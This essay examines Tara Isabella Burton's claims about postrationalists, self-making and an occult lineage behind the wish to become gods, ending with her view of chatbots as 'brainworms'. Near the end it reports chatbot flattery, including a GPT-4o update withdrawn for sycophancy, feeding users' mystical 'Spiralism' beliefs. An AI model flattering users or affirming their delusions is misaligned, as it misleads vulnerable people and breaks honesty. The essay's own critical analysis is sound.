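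This faith is common in its weaker sense, since anyone who builds a dam or develops a vaccine believes that people can remake part of the world. The only support here for the stronger claim, that members of both groups hope to become divine, is a character in a novel and the opinion of one admirer of Nietzsche. Yudkowsky does hope that people will defeat death, but he is also famous for warning that they are about to build a machine they can't control, which shows little confidence that humans can be godlike.

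The postrationalists' wish for oneness could even count against Burton's idea that they want to become divine, since a person who thinks the separate self is an illusion has less of a self to make divine. Worley says he wants people to be humble enough to doubt whether the thermos he is drinking from is really a thermos. Burton nevertheless kept her idea and broadened it in a later interview with The Republic of Letters, where she calls it "magical transhumanism" and treats it as central to the modern outlook.

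### Other reasons for leaving

Burton quotes six people she interviewed, three of whom had worked for rationalist or effective altruist organisations and left. One longtime rationalist briefly sums up the creed as "truth for truth's sake", but no contented member says whether rationalism left them wanting something more. The interviews show that some people went through this change and how they understood it, but not how common it was, and Burton doesn't estimate how many others became disillusioned.

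Worley instead traces postrationalism to a house party in Berkeley in 2014 or 2015 and a reading group that grew out of it. Its members had noticed that friends who took the Center for Applied Rationality's courses still weren't achieving their goals, so they read books on tennis, improvised theatre and adult psychological development to find out what was missing. They were looking for a way to succeed at life more than for something sacred, although Worley adds that he was anxious and depressed at the time and that thinking about it made things worse. He soon regretted the name "postrationality" because it gave an excuse to people who had never learned to reason carefully. The original circle has since drifted apart.

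*Why I'm Not A Postrat* argues that many people became disillusioned when Yudkowsky's promise of "systematic winning" failed. Public argument also grew so vicious during the 2010s that clear thinkers learned to hide behind irony. Some readers got bored. In *Rat Traps* (2024), Han remembers reading rationalist blogs with excitement from 2015, then losing interest as the writing filled with clichés and the community turned into a fandom. He had never joined the community, so he had less to lose when he drifted away. These explanations are compatible with Burton's, and one person could have had several reasons to leave.

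### How people responded

Few of the people Burton describes seem to have replied to the essay in public. Alterman's account came out the year before it, and Worley's talk is a history of the scene, not an answer to her. Rationalists had already dismissed postrationalism. When someone complained in 2020 that critics had failed to summarise the postrationalist thesis, Yudkowsky replied, "WHAT thesis", and said the group was too "post" to have one. Scott Alexander had answered critics of rationalism in general in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, saying that rationalists had been discussing the obvious objections from the beginning and were probably making new mistakes instead. The warning that Alterman received, although it didn't help him, supports Alexander on this point.

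Religious readers were more welcoming. Mosaic's *Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (2023) recommended the essay, and Peter Biles praised it in Mind Matters' *The Rational Magicians*. Biles blames materialism, the belief that nothing exists beyond the physical world, and wonders how long people can enjoy the benefits of religion without a transcendent moral order. Burton puts more blame on a liberal faith in human potential, which a person can hold with or without believing in God.

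The sharpest criticism of the essay was political. In *New Woo Review* (2023), a MetaFilter forum discussion, some readers thought it too sympathetic to people they saw as close to the far right. One began to reconsider its neutral tone after learning that a conservative advocacy group had founded the journal. Two commenters discussing the scene's links with the far right pointed to Zero H. P. Lovecraft, a pseudonymous Twitter user whom one of them described as openly racist. Burton does write that rationalists tolerated the occasional fascist in their comment sections. She also mentions the view of "progressive critics" that the metatribe can come uncomfortably close to right-wing circles, but doesn't investigate it. One commenter who knew the scene thought it unfair to hold everyone in it responsible for its Nazi sympathisers, because it was less a group than "a vibe on Twitter".

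## Where does she trace the wish to become gods?

Burton told most of the history behind her charge of "human godliness" in 2023. *Self-Made* describes how people in the West came to believe they could create themselves. *Of memes and magick*, her essay for Aeon, traces the wish to become divine from the occult writings of late antiquity to Silicon Valley.

### From God's creature to self-made man

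In Burton's account, medieval Christians believed that God made people, like plants and rivers, for purposes outside themselves. A peasant's place in society was also part of creation. Modern people instead think they decide who they are. Burton told Robinson (2023), in *How the Idea of Being "Self-Made" Arose*, that the self-makers she describes all share this belief, whether they want to get rich or to turn their lives into works of art.

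Burton starts with the painter Albrecht Dürer, who in 1500 portrayed himself facing the viewer with one hand raised, a pose that artists had reserved for Christ. Renaissance writers thought only a few geniuses had such godlike power, and called them bastard children of God or nature. Enlightenment writers went further, with popular travellers' tales in which visitors from far away found European habits absurd. These tales made rank, religion and family look like accidents, which Burton calls the "disenchantment of custom". She thinks desires then took their place as what made people who they really were.

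European dandies such as Beau Brummell claimed to belong to an aristocracy of style that nobody could buy their way into. In America, Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery, taught that anyone could rise through hard work. Burton thinks the two ideals merged in 1920s Hollywood. A star had a mysterious quality called "it", and advertisers told fans they could have it too if they wanted it enough and bought the right soap. She dislikes the result because it implies that poor people simply didn't want success badly enough. But she also values what self-making did for people like Douglass, and told Klutsey, in *Our Brands, Our Selves*, that her book isn't a simple story of decline.

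Silicon Valley comes late in Burton's account. Law & Liberty's *Advice for Influencers* mentions a chapter on transhumanism and techno-utopianism, and Cunliffe (2023), in *The self-creation myth*, singles out the Extropians, whose philosophy dates from the 1980s. They expected technology to let individuals transcend their humanity soon. Kirkus Reviews' *Self-Made* quotes Burton as writing that they wanted to turn the body into "the best possible machine".

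Burton told Klutsey that if the book has a specific target, it is the techno-utopians, who she said represent the worst of self-making today. Her examples were using dating apps, ordering home delivery, and counting one's steps and hours of sleep. Most smartphone owners do some of these things without hoping to live forever. According to Commonweal, Burton also thinks it is rash to blame Silicon Valley for the culture of self-creation. The two positions are compatible, because technology companies could have inherited an old ideal and made it much easier to follow.

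The same review quotes her grandest claim, "We have, at last, become gods", and objects that only about 15 per cent of the world's population uses Instagram. Even its users can choose not to sell themselves on it. A harsher reviewer, in Overdue's *Self Made (2023)*, accuses Burton of searching the past for examples that fit. She does show influence in some cases, though it is much harder to show that Dürer had any effect on Kim Kardashian. The Italian dandy Gabriele D'Annunzio, for example, put Nietzsche's ideas into his novels, then ruled a city on the Adriatic as a dictator, and Mussolini admired him.

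### Magic as uncommon knowledge

The Aeon essay makes a more definite connection, through the occult. Burton defines magic as "manipulating the universe through uncommon knowledge, accessible to the learned or lucky few". The magician does this to get what he wants, outside the control of organised religion. She excludes folk remedies, stage conjuring and the spells in children's novels from this definition.

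She admits that her definition of magic sounds a lot like technology and says this is no coincidence. But the definition partly assumes her conclusion, because it also fits a chemist who invents a drug, using knowledge that few people have to change the world as she wishes. The Center for the Study of World Religions' *Magic* (2026) warns that scholars disagree about what magic is and that people have often used the term as an insult. Calling a technology magical makes it sound suspect before anyone has found a fault in it.

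The magic that interests Burton most comes from Hermeticism, a tradition based on Greek writings from the first centuries CE, probably composed in Alexandria. The writers used the name of Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary sage who combined the Greek god Hermes with the Egyptian god Thoth. In a 2024 talk, *The Lost Word with Dr. Tara Isabella Burton*, Burton outlined the Hermetic theory that reality descends in levels from a supreme, impersonal God through the heavens to matter, and that things on one level correspond to things on another. According to this theory, someone who knows the correspondences can use a stone, a plant or a word to draw down power from above. The maker of the material world ranks below the supreme God, so a human being might rise past him.

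Marsilio Ficino, who translated the Hermetic writings into Latin in fifteenth-century Florence, used correspondences to alter his own moods. To become more jovial, he surrounded himself with animals, plants and music associated with Jupiter.

### From Hermes to Bryan Johnson

The Hermetic writings do tell readers to become godlike. In the passage Burton quotes, Hermes learns that he must make himself like God because only like can know like. She concludes that the highest human purpose is to become a creator, but in the passage the purpose of becoming godlike is to know God.

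Her next figure is Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, a young Italian nobleman who wrote his "Oration" in 1486 to open a public debate on 900 theses. In it, God has run out of fixed natures by the time he makes Adam, so he tells Adam to choose his own. Burton writes in Aeon that Pico thought human beings "are born to take the place of God". The speech is milder, since God says that Adam may sink to the level of the animals or rise to "the superior orders whose life is divine", which would put him among the angels. Burton's later reading was also milder, and she told The Republic of Letters that Pico's human beings create together with God.

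Brian Copenhaver, a historian of philosophy, goes much further in his 2019 book "Magic and the Dignity of Man". He argues that Pico was not a champion of human freedom. Pico didn't give the speech its title, "On the Dignity of Man", and God's words to Adam take up very little of it. Most of it urges people to discipline themselves, escape the body and lose themselves in God, with help from magic and Kabbalah, a form of Jewish mysticism. Copenhaver thinks that historians influenced by Kant read their own ideal of freedom into Pico. If he is right, the idea that Burton traces to Pico came from his modern readers.

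A misreading of Pico can still be influential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist, includes Pico in his 2005 history of transhumanist thought. But he was naming a forerunner five centuries later, which is weak evidence that Pico had anything to do with how transhumanism began.

Burton also claims that Hermeticism had an enormous influence on the whole intellectual project of the Renaissance. Frances Yates, a British historian, made a similar argument famous in "Giordano Bruno and the Hermetic Tradition" (1964). Yates thought the Renaissance magician's ambition to act on nature had helped prepare the way for modern science. In her 2024 talk, Burton borrowed Yates's phrase "Hermetic tradition" and said she had "quibbles" with it, but had no time to explain them.

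Other historians have raised more serious objections. Robert Westman found that Hermetic thinkers did little to get Copernicus's astronomy accepted. Copenhaver argued that the treatises Ficino translated contain hardly any magic, and that Ficino took his theory of magic mostly from Neoplatonist philosophers and medieval writers. Wouter Hanegraaff, who studies Western esotericism, criticised Yates for treating many different currents as one tradition.

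Burton avoids part of this criticism, since she says that Hermeticism was never a codified religion and allows for Neoplatonism and Kabbalah. But her claim that the Hermetic texts influenced Pico more than any others is hard to believe, because he drew only ten of his 900 theses from Hermes and devoted more than a hundred to Kabbalah.

For the next two centuries, Burton's evidence is largely about societies, most importantly the Freemasons, who turned the tools and ranks of medieval stonemasons into ceremonies for freethinking gentlemen. Benjamin Franklin and George Washington were both members, and she describes the ceremonies as "a kind of worship of human freedom". Membership shows that Washington knew the rituals, but he could have enjoyed them without hoping to become a god. Burton doesn't allege a conspiracy but thinks a belief once confined to occultists became an assumption that people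 now hold without noticing, and such an assumption leaves little written evidence.

The evidence is better for Aleister Crowley, the English occultist whose best-known maxim begins "Do what thou wilt". Crowley's magician needed less knowledge of nature and more command of his own will. Austin Osman Spare, who followed Crowley for a time, inspired the chaos magicians of 1970s London. They gave up the Hermetic correspondences and held that people decide what things mean, so changing what others believe changes reality. Burton sees the same principle in the "meme magicians" of the 2016 alt-right and in influencers who teach "manifesting", the practice of trying to get what one wants by concentrating on it.

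The connection to the occult is weakest for Stewart Brand, who published the Whole Earth Catalog. Its full motto, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it", is Burton's best slogan, but she identifies no occult source for it. Brand has said he took the idea from Edmund Leach, an anthropologist who told BBC listeners in 1967 that men had become like gods. *We Are as Gods*, a profile of Brand, interprets him as calling for responsible use of technology, and the second half of the motto supports that reading.

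Some early internet enthusiasts did practise magic. Mark Pesce, who created a programming language for virtual reality, held a ritual in which four personal computers stood in for the watchtowers of the elements, and an observer called for the astral plane to be "reborn in cyberspace". Shira Chess has argued that this technopaganism and the internet developed in tandem and answered many of the same desires. Her argument supports a close relationship between the two, but it doesn't show that the internet came from magic.

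Max More, the leading Extropian, urged readers to praise Lucifer as a rebel against God, and Burton takes this as proof of the movement's occult origins. But an atheist can admire Lucifer as a symbol of revolt, as some Romantic poets did, without practicing magic. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes transhumanism as mainly an American "secular scientific project".

Burton has a much stronger case with Nick Land, a British philosopher who later became a major figure on the far right. He was a devotee of Crowley and moved into Crowley's former home. He also coined the word "hyperstition" for the notion that an idea might become real merely because somebody thought it. Burton also discusses Bryan Johnson, who has spent millions trying to extend his life. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he was competing for the "status and authority" of Jesus, Satan and Buddha. His ambition is as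 grandiose as a magician's, but Burton mentions no occult influence on him.

The lineage also splits at chaos magick. A Hermetic magician believes that the universe has a hidden order he has to get right, while a chaos magician thinks there is no truth to get right. Extropians and Johnson are in the Hermetic magician's position, because persuading the public that a treatment works won't keep anybody alive. Burton sees the difference, and writes that today's internet owes more to Crowley than to Hermes. But the difference leaves the people who want to live forever and the people who spread memes with little in common except a wish for power. Rationalists, whom she mentions only to say that they have gone "a little woo", are about as far from chaos magick as anyone could be.

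An idea's origins, like its parallels with religion, don't show whether it is true. Even if we could trace Johnson's ideas in an unbroken line back to Hermes, we still wouldn't know whether doctors can slow ageing. Isaac Newton, as Burton points out, spent decades on alchemy, and nobody doubts his law of gravitation because of it.

Burton traces the wish to become gods to Christianity, her own faith, as well as to the occult. In Christianity Today's *Put Off Your Old Self-Making* (2023), the interviewer asked whether self-making could have arisen only in a Christian society, and Burton thought so. She connected it with the belief that God made people in his image, and with the Eastern Orthodox teaching that God became man so that man might become god. She thinks the modern version drops the rest of the teaching and concludes, "We should just be gods." She objects mainly to what people now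 want to do with godlike power.

### Brainworms

Burton applied her study of magic to generative AI in a two-part newsletter essay, online by the start of July 2026. In the first part, "on brainworms", she says she has no informed view on whether AI is conscious. She is interested in what chatbots bring out of language. In The Lost Word, she compares them to the Silph Scope, a device in the Pokémon games that lets players identify ghosts, because a program trained on enormous amounts of text makes visible the clusters that words, images and spiritual ideas form in human culture.

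Burton calls these clusters egregores or brainworms. They don't have to be conscious or supernatural. Like the biologist Richard Dawkins's memes, they spread because the people who pick them up pass them on. Crowley deliberately called such things into his own mind, which Burton considers "both stupid and wrong". She thinks it is stupid because the ideas can harm people even if no demon exists, and wrong because it treats language as the whole of reality and whoever controls it as a god.

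Her best example comes from LessWrong, where Adele Lopez reported in 2025 on what Burton calls the cult of "Spiralism". Reddit users who had shown no interest in AI began announcing that they had awakened mystical personalities in their chatbots. They shared "spells" for awakening more such personalities and posted text as "dyads", or human-AI pairs. Some later panicked and renounced it all.

Chatbot flattery may explain much of the episode, although it looks very like an idea spreading from host to host. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and a chatbot like that will encourage a user who begins to talk about gods.

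Burton's other example is weaker. The researcher Matthew Watkins got an older OpenAI model, GPT-3, to speak as a loving goddess called Leilan. He and Jessica Rumbelow had reported on LessWrong in 2023 that "Leilan" was among the odd entries in the model's vocabulary that made it behave erratically, probably because they had rarely appeared in its training data. The model's response to such a word is poor evidence of the ideas that all human beings share.

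Burton thinks people risk losing the part of themselves that thinks in private. Other people pass on brainworms too, but they are more than that, whereas she thinks a chatbot has nothing else to offer. Yet its chat window invites the openness people usually keep for one another. In The Lost Word's *on inoculating yourself against brainworms*, she recalls asking a group chat of writers for their opinions of an article she hadn't finished reading. One of them asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. This annoyed her until she realised she had already handed over her own judgement to the group.

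She spent a month in Venice that year, communicating with people at home only by letter. She also recommends novels, and calls a conversation with a chatbot "a kind of anti-novel". A novelist writing alone uses a shared language to reach one person reading alone, whereas a chatbot's reader receives the shared language itself, through an imitation of a person. She therefore wants the movement to "stay human" to become a movement to "stay private" as well.

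One reader of the first part was surprised, having heard for years that people are too isolated. Although "Self-Made" contains much the same complaint, Burton had never wanted to dissolve the individual into the group. In a 2023 interview with Plough, she said there was something "irreducible and holy and good" about each person. She distrusts a self that people build from their desires, because so many of those desires come from advertisers and friends, and she wants to protect the conscience that can examine them.

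The harm Burton fears requires only an ordinary chatbot and a willing user, and it happens to one mind at a time. It has little to do with AI doom, and would remain a problem even if every AI lab stopped work tomorrow. She says she has no structural solution, and suggests reading novels from the days when people could trust that a human had written them.
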